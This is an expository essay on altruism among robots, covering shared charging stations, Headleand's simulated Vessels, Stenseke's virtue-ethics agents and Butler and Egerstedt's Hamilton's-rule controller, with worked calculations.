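# Altruism among robots and whether it requires shared ethical rules

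## What altruism means for a robot

Research on altruism among robots concerns machines that put themselves at a disadvantage so that another machine gains. They can give up time, battery charge or progress on a task, or accept a greater risk of damage. Many of the ideas come from biology, which has a theory of when animals help one another to their own detriment. Others come from moral philosophy and from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The work ranges from simulated vehicles with a few wires to teams of wheeled robots that plan their routes by numerical optimisation.

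Muñoz, Sempé and Drogoul's *Sharing a Charging Station in Collective Robotics* describes mobile robots in a Paris laboratory, meant for jobs such as delivering mail and guiding visitors, that had to recharge themselves at a single station. A robot programmed only to keep its own battery charged heads for the station when its charge runs low and keeps trying until it connects. When several robots do this together, they surround the station and block the way in. The researchers changed the program so that a robot that took a quick look around the charging area and could not see the station gave up, wandered for at least fifteen seconds and tried again later. Three robots with this program took turns charging through a one-hour run. Starting with different amounts of charge helped, and some still connected with only about two minutes of running time left.

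A more generous robot whose battery is in decent shape would give up its place at the charger to another robot that is nearly empty. Headleand (2016), in *Simulating Ethical Behaviour in Virtual Characters*, simulated vehicles that do roughly this. This behaviour raises two questions. How can a designer specify when the robot should give way and when it should keep its place? And does the arrangement work only if every robot follows the same rule, which could mean anything from identical code to a few common requirements, or can a generous robot share a charger with selfish ones?

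### Altruism and cooperation

Biologists distinguish altruism from cooperation by whether helping leaves the helper worse off overall. In *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, Floreano and Keller (2010) define cooperation as an act that raises the fitness of both the helper and the recipient, and altruism as an act that lowers the helper's own fitness. Fitness means reproductive success for an animal, but for the robots in their experiments it is a score that decides whose control program the next generation inherits.

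Whether an act is cooperative or altruistic can depend on the robot's other options. In one task, ten robots, each about the size of a sugar cube, share an arena with tokens that they can push towards a white wall. One robot can move a small token, and delivering it earns that robot one point. A large token takes at least two robots to move, and delivering it earns one point for every robot in the group. If the arena holds only large tokens, pushing them is cooperation, because there is no other way to score and the pushers gain along with everyone else. If there are small tokens too, pushing a large one becomes altruistic. It earns each pusher the same single point as a small token but is harder to deliver. A robot that pushes large tokens therefore gives up points it could have earned from small ones, while robots that did nothing still get a point for each large token delivered.

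How much an act sets a robot back, then, depends on what else the robot could have been doing. An *altruistic act* sets back the robot performing it and benefits another, while *cooperation* is acting together in a way that benefits everyone taking part. Both definitions depend only on an act's effects, so nothing inside the robot has to resemble kindness.

The Paris robots are closer to cooperation than to altruism by this test. A robot that leaves a crowded charging area loses some time, but Muñoz and colleagues expected leaving to benefit that robot too, because staying would have kept it stuck in the jam. A robot that gives up a charging place it already holds is a clearer case of altruism.

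### What a robot can lose

Robots do not normally have offspring, so a designer who wants to compare one robot's loss with another's gain needs a different measure. Battery charge is the obvious one. In the Paris experiments, one minute at the charging station provided about five minutes of running time, so a robot that unplugged two minutes early would have given up about ten minutes of work. Robots can also pass charge to one another. *Social Behavior Based Collaborative Self-Organization in Multi-Robot Systems*, a Purdue University dissertation, includes simulations of convoys whose members shared energy and took turns in the central position, where a robot uses the least energy. These convoys travelled over four times as far without losing a robot as convoys that did neither.

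A robot that loses time often loses progress on its task too. *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* (Butler and Egerstedt, 2025) replaces biological fitness with productivity, which in its simplest example is the rate at which a robot approaches its destination. A robot that backs up to let another through has negative productivity while it reverses. In Hamilton's rule, this is the cost to the robot, and the other robot's faster progress is the benefit.

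Altruism can also mean accepting a greater risk of damage. In *Cooperative Risk-Aware Exploration in Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems Using Algorithmic Altruism*, Butler, Certório and colleagues (2026) give each robot a number for its value to the mission and multiply it by the hazard along its route. In one simulation, two of the four robots had a value of 40 and two had a value of 15. The same dangerous patch of ground therefore counted less than half as much for a lower-value robot as for a higher-value one, and under the altruistic planner the lower-value robots did more of the exploring near hazards. *Collaborative Altruistic Safety in Coupled Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the safety of agents whose movements affect each other. A team can even give up a whole robot, as in *Resource Allocation with Multi-Team Collaboration Based on Hamilton's Rule* (2025),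 which treats robots as a resource that teams with different missions can share.

Comparing costs and benefits requires a common unit, which is hard to find. Butler and Egerstedt acknowledge that the units don't match even in their simplest example, where the cost is a rate of progress and the benefit describes how such a rate changes. Whoever decides how many seconds of delay equal one dented wheel also largely decides how much the robots will help each other.

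### One owner or several

A *multi-robot system* is a set of robots built to pursue one common goal. Altruism is easy to justify in such a system because one robot's loss and another's gain both affect that same goal. If a laboratory owns all three mail robots, it does not much care which of them runs short of charge, as long as the mail arrives. Engineers already like robot teams because the rest can carry on when one breaks down. Butler and Egerstedt ask whether, since a team can survive losing a robot, some robots should volunteer for the risky jobs.

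A hospital corridor might hold a delivery robot owned by a pharmacy supplier and a cleaning robot owned by a contractor. Harvey Mudd College's *Altruism in Multi Robot Communities* calls such a group a *multi-robot community*. The robots in a community have different owners and goals but share a space or its resources, and they generally have no overall score to maximise together. A community can include whole teams as well as single robots.

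Helping is harder to justify when robots have different owners, because the contractor pays for the cleaning robot's lost minutes while the pharmacy gets the benefit. The common engineering method of rewarding robots for completed tasks also fails, since a delivered parcel is worth nothing to a robot whose job is cleaning floors. Both robots could, however, benefit from lower costs. The Harvey Mudd group therefore has robots do jobs for one another without a reward or a promise of anything in return, and lets helping relationships develop between willing robots, with some protection against selfish ones.

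The definition applies to single acts, so helping can count as altruism even if it amounts to delayed trade over a long enough period. The robot that helps is worse off at the time, and it may never meet a robot that helps it in return.

### Hamilton's rule

The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in the 1960s when natural selection should favour an act that harms the animal performing it. *Hamilton's rule* is the condition

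rb > c

where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to the one it helps, and *r* is their *relatedness*, or genetic similarity. Helping can spread because a relative is likely to carry the same genes, including whatever genes led to the helping.

Butler and Egerstedt give the example of a lioness who could feed her sister's starving cub with food that would otherwise go to her own healthy one. Her sister gains one surviving cub, so b = 1. The lioness's own cub becomes a little less likely to survive, which they count as a quarter of a cub, so c = 0.25. They set r at 0.5, the usual figure for full sisters. Then

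rb = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

which is more than 0.25, and the rule favours feeding the cub. Had the other lioness been a distant relation with r = 0.1, the weighted benefit would have been only 0.1, and the food should have stayed at home.

In robot control the formula stays the same but relatedness changes its meaning. It becomes the weight that a robot gives another robot's goal relative to its own. This is a bigger change than it looks. The relatedness of two lionesses is a fact about their ancestry, and biologists use the rule to explain behaviour that evolution has already produced. For two robots on a corridor floor, no such fact exists. Someone has to choose r, and the rule then works as an instruction: help whenever the weighted benefit exceeds the cost. Hamilton's rule cannot tell the designer whether 0.5 was the right number. (Robots with evolved controllers are a different matter, since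 they can have something like genes.)

### Two robots and a charger

The rule covers one robot deciding about one act. When the other robot is also choosing, the game-theory concept of a *Nash equilibrium* is useful. This is a situation in which no agent can do better, by its own measure, by changing only its own action.

Suppose robots A and B share a charger. Once a day, each of them is charging with plenty of battery left when the other arrives nearly empty. The robot at the charger can help by leaving, or it can stay. With the numbers from the lioness example, leaving lowers the helper's score by 0.25 and raises the other robot's by 1. The gain is larger because a robot that runs flat in a corridor loses far more than the few minutes of charging the helper gives up. The last two columns show each robot's score if its designer adds half of the other robot's gain to its own.

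| What they do | A's own gain | B's own gain | A's score with r = 0.5 | B's score with r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both help | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.125 | 1.125 |
| Only A helps | −0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| Only B helps | 1 | −0.25 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| Neither helps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In terms of its own gain alone, A gets 0.75 by helping and 1 by staying put if B helps. If B does not help, A gets −0.25 by helping and 0 by staying put. A does better by staying put in both cases, and so does B. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The only equilibrium is the bottom row, where neither helps, even though both would gain more in the top row, where both help.

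With the weighted scores, A now does better by helping. If B helps, A scores 1.125 by helping and 0.875 by staying. If B does not, A scores 0.25 by helping and 0 by staying. The gain from helping is rb − c = 0.25 in both cases, and the only equilibrium is for both robots to help. Butler and colleagues call this a *social Nash equilibrium*, an equilibrium in which each robot's score is its own result plus a weighted sum of everyone else's. When all the weights on others are zero, it is the ordinary Nash equilibrium.

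The case that matters for the second question is a mixed one, in which A has a weight of 0.5 and B counts only its own gain. A helps, B does not, and neither can do better by its own measure, so this too is an equilibrium. A keeps losing 0.25 every day. Whether this arrangement works depends on who owns the robots. Together they gain 0.75, which is half of the 1.5 they would gain if both helped but still more than nothing. An owner of both robots therefore benefits from A's rule even though B does not share it, but if A has a separate owner, that owner loses money.

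### Whether such a robot is good

An *ethical rule* that engineers can build is a designer's instruction that makes a robot's choices depend on the welfare of others. For robots, welfare means things like battery charge, task progress and freedom from damage. "Ethical" here describes behaviour, and some researchers think even this use of the word goes too far.

Amanda Sharkey (2017), in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, examines several machines whose makers described them in moral terms. Alan Winfield and colleagues programmed one robot to stop other robots, standing in for humans, from driving into a hole. When two needed rescuing at once, it sometimes dithered because it had been given no way to decide which to save first, though the dithering can look like a moral struggle. Sharkey would call this work on safety. Her deeper doubt draws on the philosopher Patricia Churchland,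 who argues that morality in mammals grows out of biology. An animal avoids pain and looks after itself, then extends that concern to its young and its kin. Current robots have no living body and cannot care even about themselves, so they have no concern to extend. Sharkey grants that she cannot prove this will never change. She also worries that calling a machine ethical makes it easier for the people who built and deployed it to forget that they are the ones responsible.

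This seems right about the word and is a good reason to define altruism by its effects. It also clarifies what "cost" means. When a robot gives up its charging place, its task suffers, which is a loss to whoever wanted the task done, but the robot does not lose anything in the way a hungry lioness does.

Sharkey recommends keeping robots out of roles that need moral understanding, such as minding children or deciding whom to kill. She also sets out the opposing view, held by philosophers including James Moor and Wendell Wallach, that machines are becoming more powerful and autonomous, so people should build in whatever ethical behaviour they can, even if it falls well short of a human's. Sharkey can answer that nobody has to use a robot to mind children. That answer is much weaker for robots at a charger, which need no grasp of human social life and will get in each other's way whatever people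 call them.

If the designers are responsible, as Sharkey insists, they cannot avoid choosing how the robots treat one another. Muñoz and colleagues list three options for a shared charging station: the robots can compete, with the first to arrive charging first; the designer can rank them in advance; or the robots can negotiate according to need. The researchers thought negotiation would work best but judged it to be beyond real robots at the time. They chose competition, knowing that the first robot to arrive might not have the emptiest battery.

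## Altruism from simple reactions

Robots can take turns at a charger according to need without negotiating. In Headleand's simulations, each robot needed only a coloured lamp, a sensor that detected the other robots' lamps, and some wiring to the wheels. The robots did not plan or calculate what they would lose by giving way. One version of the wiring kept almost the whole group running, while another left up to two thirds of it with flat batteries.

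### From Braitenberg's vehicles to the Vessels

In 1984 the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described a series of imaginary vehicles whose sensors drive their motors directly. One of the simplest has a light sensor and a motor on each side. If each sensor speeds up the motor on its own side, the vehicle turns away from a lamp. If the wires cross, it speeds towards the lamp. Braitenberg called these two versions fear and aggression. In the vehicle he called love, light slows the motors, so it drives up to a lamp and stops there. The names describe how the behaviour might look to an observer, since the vehicles contain only wiring.

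Headleand wanted to find the simplest mechanism that an observer could describe as ethical. He called his machines *Vessels* and gave them solar panels, a battery and white lights to charge under. A Vessel charges better the closer it gets to a light, and its battery slowly drains when it moves away. A lamp on its back shines blue when the Vessel is doing well and red when it is doing badly, according to a welfare score:

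welfare = light + (charge − 0.5) − bump

The light term rises steadily from 0 at the outer edge of the charging zone to 0.5 where the light is strongest. Charge is the battery level, from 0 to 1. The bump term is 0.5 if another Vessel has hit this one and 0 otherwise, so welfare runs from −1 to +1. (The thesis prints a light term that grows as the Vessel moves away from the light. This looks like a slip, because the accompanying text has pleasure growing towards the light, and a picture of a crowded charger has the innermost Vessels at a full score of 1.)

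"Pleasure" and "pain" are labels for this number. In BBC News' *Meet the 'ethical' robots that behave like penguins*, Headleand says his agents are not ethical but can look that way to an observer, and that this is good enough for a simulation. Sharkey's objection to calling robots good therefore doesn't apply to the experiment, though it might apply to the article's headline.

Headleand tested the Vessels only in simulation, using NetLogo, a program for simulating many simple agents. He put 15 Vessels of one design into a square world 26 units across with one, two or three lights. He ran each combination of design and number of lights 200 times for 10,000 time steps and counted the Vessels that still had charge at the end. *Towards ethical robots* (2016), a conference paper he wrote with his two supervisors, covers the egoist and altruist designs, and his thesis also covers two designs between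 them.

### Four designs

The *egoist* is Braitenberg's love vehicle with a battery. Its two light sensors connect to its two motors, and it drives to the nearest light and stops there. It cannot detect other Vessels, so it stays at the light with a full battery while others behind it run out of power. Two egoists that meet head-on cannot back away, so both stay there until their batteries run out.

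Headleand made the *hedonist* by adding wires from four bump sensors to the motors. A knock from behind sends the Vessel forward, a knock on one side turns it away and a knock on the front makes it reverse. The hedonist still has no information about how other Vessels are doing, but it can look polite because it shuffles forward and makes room when a Vessel bumps into it from behind. Something like social classes appeared around a crowded light. The first arrivals settled in the middle with full welfare and hardly moved. Latecomers circled them and pushed inwards, with welfare scores typically between 0.3 and 0.8. Occasionally a latecomer found a gap and pushed an insider out, and the two then swapped both places and behaviour.

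The *utilitarian* also has a colour sensor, which Headleand called an empathy sensor. It detects the lamps of all Vessels within five units, including the Vessel's own. Red light speeds up the motors and blue light slows them down, so a Vessel drives off when its neighbours are low on charge and stays when they are well charged. When there was only one light, the well-charged Vessels in the middle repeatedly moved out and the deprived ones moved in. Headleand compared this to emperor penguins rotating through a huddle to keep warm. When there were several lights, Vessels left the crowded ones and spread out fairly evenly.

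In the simulation, the empathy sensor's reading is an average of the welfare scores nearby, with closer Vessels counting for more. A Vessel at distance *d* gets the weight

w = 1 − d/5

and the reading is the sum of each weight times that Vessel's welfare *h*, divided by the sum of the weights:

reading = Σ(w × h) / Σw

Suppose a Vessel is sitting at a light with a welfare of 0.9. One neighbour, a unit away, is charging comfortably at 0.5. Two others, two and three units away, are short of charge and have been bumped, which puts them at −0.6 and −0.7. The neighbours' weights are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The Vessel's own weight is 1, because its distance from itself is zero. The utilitarian's reading is

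(0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.9) / (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 1) = 0.66 / 2.8 ≈ 0.24

which is positive, so the Vessel stays. Without its own welfare, the reading is

(0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.7) / (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4) = −0.24 / 1.8 ≈ −0.13

and the Vessel drives off. The weights do a job similar to relatedness in Hamilton's rule, except that they depend on distance. A utilitarian always counts itself for more than any one neighbour, although several needy neighbours together can outweigh it.

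The *altruist* leaves itself out of the reading. Headleand imagined a shield that stops the empathy sensor from picking up the Vessel's own lamp, though he admitted that this wouldn't work with real light and suggested coded infrared or radio instead. He also proposed adjustable resistors that turn down the response to red or to blue. A Vessel that ignores blue is "charitable", since only neighbours in trouble affect it, while one that ignores red is "elitist" and relaxes among the well-off. The altruists he simulated were charitable and counted only neighbours with a welfare of 0 or below. In the example, this excludes the comfortable neighbour too, and the reading falls to −0.64.

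| Design | Mean survivors out of 15, one light | Two lights | Three lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egoist | 7.2 | 8.8 | 9.0 |
| Hedonist | 10.0 | 10.7 | 11.4 |
| Utilitarian | 11.5 | 12.2 | 13.8 |
| Altruist | 4.9 | 6.3 | 7.4 |

Tripling the number of lights saved fewer than two more egoists on average, and six out of 15 still died. Head-on jams probably account for many of those deaths, because they kill Vessels however many lights there are. Much of the hedonists' lead over the egoists therefore comes from being able to reverse out of a collision, which has nothing to do with concern for others. Comparing hedonists with utilitarians shows the effect of sensing other Vessels' welfare, which saved between 1.5 and 2.4 more Vessels.

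### Why the altruists died

The altruists had all the hardware of the utilitarians but did worse than the egoists. Headleand traced the altruists' paths in a world with one light and found that those that died had just driven away from the light or were on their way back to it.

An altruist leaves as soon as a needy Vessel comes close, however little charge it has. It then uses up charge looking for another place. When it finds one, the Vessel already there leaves, and the newcomer may have only a short time to charge before another needy Vessel appears. Each departure is an altruistic act, but the benefit is small because the recipient soon gives up the place too. The whole group spends its time travelling between lights, and hardly any of the Vessels charge fully.

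The wiring also cannot detect whether leaving would help. A red lamp within five units sets the altruist moving even if there is a free charging place beside it. In terms of Hamilton's rule, the Vessel responds to how badly off its neighbour is rather than how much the neighbour would gain, and it does not take its own cost into account.

Headleand took the result as support for philosophers who call altruism destructive because it treats the altruist as expendable. He attributed the collapse solely to the Vessel ignoring itself. But unlike the utilitarians, his altruists also ignored every neighbour that was doing well. In the worked example, leaving out the Vessel itself lowers the reading by 0.37, and leaving out the comfortable neighbour lowers it by another 0.51. An altruist that ignores itself but counts all its neighbours would have been easy to test, and might have moved around much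 less. Without that test, the 4.9 survivors are evidence against this particular altruist but only weak evidence against altruism in general.

### Helping only when well off

Headleand then gave the altruist a two-part rule. A Vessel must preserve itself, and it must not stop another Vessel from preserving itself unless giving way would conflict with the first part. He got the idea of ranked rules from Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, although Asimov's laws put the robot's own survival last.

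In hardware, the change is a switch on the empathy sensor. While the Vessel's own welfare is positive, the sensor works and the Vessel behaves as an altruist. When its welfare drops below zero, the switch disconnects the sensor and the Vessel looks after itself. Headleand says the Vessel then becomes an egoist, but the switch as he describes it leaves the bump sensors connected, so the Vessel should behave more like a hedonist.

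With this threshold rule, the Vessels took turns, charging until their welfare was positive and then moving aside for others. An average of 14.1 Vessels survived with one light, 14.2 with two and 14.8 with three. The single switch had saved about nine of the 15 Vessels in the one-light world.

The welfare formula suggests why this works so well. In full light, a Vessel's welfare equals its charge, or its charge minus 0.5 if another Vessel is bumping into it. So in a crowd, where bumping is common, a Vessel tends to keep its place until its battery is half full. Outside the charging zone, its welfare is again its charge minus 0.5, so a Vessel with less than half a battery stops responding to others and heads back to a light. In practice, the rule is close to an instruction for a Vessel to give way only when its battery is more than half full.

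Headleand also varied the threshold, calling the version at −0.3 "Egoist Bias" and the version at +0.3 "Altruistic Bias". These labels are reversed for the mechanism he describes. A Vessel with a threshold of −0.3 keeps helping when it is already in some trouble, so it should be more altruistic than one with a threshold of +0.3, which helps only when it is doing well.

| Helps while its welfare is above | Headleand's label | One light | Two lights | Three lights |
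|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | Egoist Bias | 13.2 | 13.6 | 14.1 |
| 0 | Value Vessel | 14.1 | 14.2 | 14.8 |
| +0.3 | Altruistic Bias | 12.6 | 12.9 | 13.4 |

Either the labels were swapped or the program didn't match the description. If the description is right, a Vessel in a crowd would give way at about 20 per cent charge with the lower threshold, and would block others until it reached about 80 per cent with the higher one. Either behaviour would plausibly cause a few deaths. The threshold of zero did best whether or not the labels were swapped.

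Headleand concluded that having a switch matters much more than where it is set. That holds in comparison with pure altruists, but the setting also matters to an owner who has to replace dead robots. With three lights, average deaths were 0.2 at a threshold of zero and 1.6 at a threshold of +0.3.

### Learning when to help

Headleand set the threshold by hand. In *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, Stenseke (2022) simulated agents that learn when to help. In a tragedy of the commons, everyone acts in their own interest and ends up worse off as a result. The agents' design comes from virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that focuses on character. Aristotle, for example, thought of courage as a mean between cowardice and recklessness.

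The agents live in BridgeWorld, which has a central island connected by bridges to four outer islands. Food grows on one outer island at a time and moves to another every four days. Each day an agent crosses a bridge, collects 1.25 units of food if it has picked the right island, comes home and eats one unit. If it has less than one unit left, it starves. On the outward crossing, an agent has a 10 per cent chance of falling into the water, where it drowns unless another agent on the same bridge rescues it.

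Agents can help by telling one another where the food is, giving food to an agent that begs, or attempting a rescue. Giving food and attempting a rescue are altruistic because the helper loses food or risks its life, while an agent that gives directions loses nothing. Three numbers between −1 and +1, for honesty, generosity and courage, determine how an agent responds. It gives food if its generosity is above zero, whether or not it can spare any. It attempts a rescue if its courage is greater than the strength of the current, a random number on the same scale.

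After each response, the agent adjusted the relevant number up or down depending on what its designer chose to reward. Selfish agents got a reward for keeping their food and staying out of the water. A second kind got a reward when others praised them and a penalty when others blamed them. A hybrid kind combined selfish and selfless goals. Stenseke also tested agents that did not learn, and in some runs let agents copy the numbers of a more successful agent with the same goal. New agents replaced those that died. Most inherited the average of two other agents' numbers, and a few started with random ones. Each run had 100 agents and lasted 1,000 days, and Stenseke repeated each condition ten times.

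| What the agents' learning rewarded | Mean death rate | Standard deviation | Deaths per day, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no learning) | 2.45 | 0.51 | 12.3 |
| Selfish behaviour | 3.04 | 0.26 | 15.2 |
| Selfish behaviour, with copying | 4.08 | 0.91 | 20.4 |
| Praise from others | 2.22 | 0.04 | 11.1 |
| Praise from others, with copying | 2.29 | 0.08 | 11.4 |
| Selfish and selfless goals | 1.84 | 0.03 | 9.2 |
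| Selfish and selfless goals, with copying | 1.80 | 0.03 | 9.0 |

The last column multiplies the death rate by five because Stenseke divides daily deaths by five in his graphs to make them easier to read, and the rates from the repeated runs seem to be on the same scale. About ten of the 100 agents fall in every day, and selfish agents learn not to rescue anyone, so the true figure could not be three deaths a day.

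The agents with mixed goals had about 40 per cent fewer deaths than the selfish ones. Praise worked less well and barely beat no learning, which somewhat surprised Stenseke. He thinks this is because praise encourages reckless rescues and gifts that leave the giver with too little for itself.

The rescue rule lets us calculate how much courage is too much. In a current of strength *s*, both agents survive a rescue attempt with probability (1 − *s*)/2 and otherwise both drown, so the expected number of survivors is 1 − *s*. If nobody tries, only the agent that stayed out of the water survives. An attempt therefore raises the expected number of survivors only when *s* is below zero, which is when it has a better than even chance of success. This makes the best value for courage 0, halfway between cowardice and recklessness. Hamilton's rule gives the same answer if the rescuer values the other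 agent's life as much as its own.

An agent that attempted every rescue would do no better than one that attempted none, because across all current strengths, half its attempts would save a life each and the other half would lose one. So if praise did make agents reckless, their advantage over the selfish agents probably came from sharing food and giving honest directions.

Indiscriminate helping had opposite effects in the two studies. Headleand's altruists died more often than his egoists, but Stenseke's praise-seekers died less often than his selfish agents. This is probably partly because helping wastes energy in only one of the studies. A gift of food in BridgeWorld moves 1.25 units from one agent to another, so nothing is lost. A Vessel that gives up its place has to drive somewhere else, and the charge it uses on the way benefits nobody. In both studies, though, the best results came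 from agents that also took their own interests into account.

### Reading the survival figures

Headleand himself says that survival is not an ideal measure of ethical behaviour, and he later had human observers judge videos of other simulated characters. Survival also doesn't measure how well a working robot does its job. A Vessel only has to stay charged, so it loses nothing else by spending all day swapping places. A mail robot with the threshold rule could have an excellent survival record but deliver very little mail. Stenseke adds that a death rate doesn't measure values such as equality and justice, and that no agent inside the system can observe it.

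Headleand's tables give averages but don't show how much the runs varied. An average of 7.4 survivors could mean seven or eight in every run, or 15 in half the runs and almost none in the rest. An owner might well prefer the first, because the second would sometimes mean losing the whole fleet. The main comparisons still hold, because even if every run had ended with all 15 alive or all 15 dead, chance would typically shift an average over 200 runs by only about half a Vessel. That is too little to explain the gap between 4.9 and 14.1, though it could easily explain the gap between 8.8 and 9.0.

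The bigger limitation for the question of whether robots need shared rules is that each population had only one kind of agent. All 15 Vessels in a run had the same wiring, and all 100 agents in BridgeWorld had the same kind of goal, although their levels of courage and generosity could differ. Headleand suggested, as future work, giving individual Vessels different wiring and copying whichever did best. Stenseke expected selfish agents to exploit selfless ones in a mixed population but did not simulate one.

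The threshold rule could easily work less well in a group that includes egoists. A Vessel that gives up its place to another Vessel with the same rule can expect others to make room for it later, but an egoist will keep the place permanently. The rule also relies on every lamp being accurate, since a Vessel whose lamp was stuck on red would get a place at the charger whenever it asked.

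## Weighing another robot's gain against one's own loss

The wiring in Headleand's Vessels could detect how badly a neighbour was doing, but not how much the neighbour would gain if the Vessel moved. Butler and Egerstedt's proposed controller estimates both the other robot's gain and the robot's own loss before allowing a movement. It also comes with a mathematical guarantee about the whole group, and readers can work out from the proof how far that guarantee depends on every robot following the rule.

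### Two robots that must swap places

In the simplest simulation, two robots each have to reach the other's starting point. If they come within a set distance, a built-in repulsion pushes them apart, more strongly as the gap closes. When both robots simply head for their destinations, they meet in the middle and stop, because the repulsion cancels each robot's drive forwards.

Butler and Egerstedt measure a robot's productivity as

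P = (x* − x) · u

where *x* is its position, *x\** is its destination and *u* is the velocity its controller commands. A robot 4 metres from its destination has a productivity of 4 if it drives straight there at 1 metre per second, 0 if it drives sideways and −4 if it reverses. The cost of a movement is −P. The benefit to the other robot is the change that the movement makes to the repulsion, counted as positive if the other robot then gets an easier run to its destination.

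The controller rejects any movement whose cost is greater than its weighted benefit. With equal weights, this was enough to break the deadlock and let the robots get past each other.

The weights come from the importance of each robot's goal. If robot *i*'s goal has importance *w_i* and robot *j*'s has importance *w_j*, then robot *i*'s relatedness to robot *j* is

r_ij = w_j / w_i

Suppose a blue robot has an importance of 1 and a red one has 4. Blue then multiplies red's gains by 4, and red multiplies blue's gains by 0.25. The ratio of importances has no upper limit, unlike genetic relatedness, which never goes above 1, so a robot can count another's goal for far more than its own. When Butler and Egerstedt made the blue robot less important than the red one, blue backed away from its destination until there was room to pass, then took the longer way round.

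The two robots' weights always multiply to 1, so no pair of importance values can produce the weights in the earlier charger example, where both were 0.5.

### From distance to a condition on each movement

To extend this to larger groups and other tasks, Butler and Egerstedt use a *Lyapunov function*. This is a quantity that is zero when a system has reached its goal and positive everywhere else, so a robot that keeps reducing it is making progress. For a robot driving to a destination, they use half the squared distance:

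V = ½ × distance²

A robot's progress is good enough if V̇ + σV ≤ 0, where V̇ is the rate at which V changes and σ is a positive number the designer chooses. With σ = 0.5, a robot 4 metres away has V = 8, so V must fall by at least 4 per second, which requires a speed of 1 metre per second. At 2 metres, the robot needs half that speed.

Another robot's action affects V̇ indirectly. If robot *j* changes its velocity, its position starts to change differently, which alters the repulsion on robot *i* and so alters robot *i*'s velocity. V̇ for robot *i* depends on where robot *j* is, but robot *j*'s current command appears only in the rate at which V̇ changes. Butler and Egerstedt therefore differentiate once more and use

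φ_i = V̈_i + (σ₁ + σ₂)V̇_i + σ₁σ₂V_i

with two of the designer's tuning numbers instead of one. If φ_i is zero or negative, robot *i* is making enough progress. If it is positive, the robot is falling short. This step also puts costs and benefits into the same units, which they are not in the swapping example.

The terms in φ_i fall into two groups:

φ_i = b_i + Σ_j a_ij

Here b_i covers robot *i*'s own situation and action, and a_ij is the effect of robot *j* on robot *i*'s progress. Negative values are good for robot *i*. With the subscripts reversed, a_ji is robot *i*'s effect on robot *j*. The condition that each robot has to satisfy is

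b_i + Σ_j r_ij a_ji ≤ 0

where the sum covers all the robots that robot *i* affects. In the language of Hamilton's rule, b_i is the cost and −a_ji is the benefit, so the weighted benefits must at least equal the cost.

While the robots are running, each controller first works out the command that would take its robot towards its own goal. It then adjusts that command to meet the condition, which for these simulated robots is a small optimisation problem that computers can solve quickly. The calculation needs a lot of information about each neighbour: its goal, importance and position, and the positions of its own neighbours. It also needs an estimate of how fast the robot's own command is changing, and Butler and Egerstedt assume that the error in this estimate is small.

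The condition doesn't always make a robot helpful. If robot *i* is making excellent progress, b_i is strongly negative, and the robot can meet the condition while holding a neighbour back, as long as its own gain is bigger than the neighbour's loss after weighting.

### What the group is guaranteed

If every robot meets its condition, the weighted total of all the φs cannot be positive. To see why, take robot *i*'s condition and multiply it by w_i. Since w_i r_ij = w_j, this gives

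w_i b_i + Σ_j w_j a_ji ≤ 0

Now add up these inequalities for all the robots:

Σ_i w_i b_i + Σ_i Σ_j w_j a_ji ≤ 0

The double sum contains each effect of one robot on another once, multiplied by the importance of the robot that feels it. At this point the effects are grouped by the robot that causes them. Grouping them instead by the robot that feels them does not change the total, and the inequality becomes

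Σ_i w_i (b_i + Σ_j a_ij) = Σ_i w_i φ_i ≤ 0

An invented example with two robots shows what this allows.

| | Robot 1 (importance 1) | Robot 2 (importance 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Own term, b | 3 | −2 |
| Effect on the other robot | −1 | 4 |
| Relatedness to the other robot | 4 | 0.25 |
| Condition | 3 + 4 × (−1) = −1 | −2 + 0.25 × 4 = −1 |
| Progress, φ | 3 + 4 = 7 | −2 − 1 = −3 |
| Weighted φ | 7 | −12 |

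Both robots meet their conditions and the weighted total is −5, as the proof requires. Without the weights, the total would be +4, because robot 1 falls behind by more than robot 2 gets ahead. The guarantee still holds because robot 2's goal counts four times as much.

The inequality describes a single moment, but it has consequences for the whole journey. If all the robots use the same σ₁ and σ₂ and always meet their conditions, the weighted total of the Vs has to shrink towards zero. Every robot would eventually reach its destination, including the unimportant ones. However, the theorem assumes that each robot can always find a command that meets its condition.

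Butler and Egerstedt also assume that any robot affected by another affects it in return. This holds for repulsion but not for their own example of cyclists, where a leading cyclist shelters the riders behind without being affected by them. The regrouping above doesn't seem to need the assumption, because a one-way influence can be included in the sums as a two-way influence with one side equal to zero.

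### Eight robots with very unequal goals

Butler and Egerstedt tested the condition in a simulation of eight robots crossing a shared space. In one run, all eight had an importance of 1. In another, a blue robot had an importance of 10⁶, an orange one had 10³ and the other six had 1. In the second run, the other robots changed course to avoid delaying the blue one. Some moved away from their own destinations for a time, but the weighted total met the guarantee throughout.

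With these numbers, the weighted total almost entirely measures the blue robot's progress. If blue's φ were −1, the six ordinary robots could each have a φ of 100,000 without breaking the guarantee. The run is therefore a good demonstration of giving way, but the total is a poor measure of how well the group as a whole did.

The results are trajectories and graphs of φ, and they don't compare travel times with those under a simpler traffic rule. The repulsion pushes robots apart but does not guarantee that they won't collide. The condition also accounts for only the immediate effect of each movement, so a robot has no reason to reverse now to give its neighbour a large benefit ten seconds later.

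### If a robot breaks the rule or the weights disagree

The theorem covers only groups in which every robot meets its condition. What happens otherwise is not something Butler and Egerstedt report, but it can be inferred from their proof. Suppose robot *k* exceeds its condition by an amount e_k:

b_k + Σ_j r_kj a_jk = e_k > 0

Multiplying by w_k and adding the other robots' conditions as before gives

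Σ_i w_i φ_i ≤ w_k e_k

The bound on the weighted total loosens from 0 to w_k e_k. In the two-robot example, suppose robot 1 drives on instead of backing up, so that its own term is −1 and its effect on robot 2 is +2. Its condition then comes to −1 + 4 × 2 = 7, which raises the bound to 7. The actual total is only 3 because robot 2 is still doing better than its condition requires.

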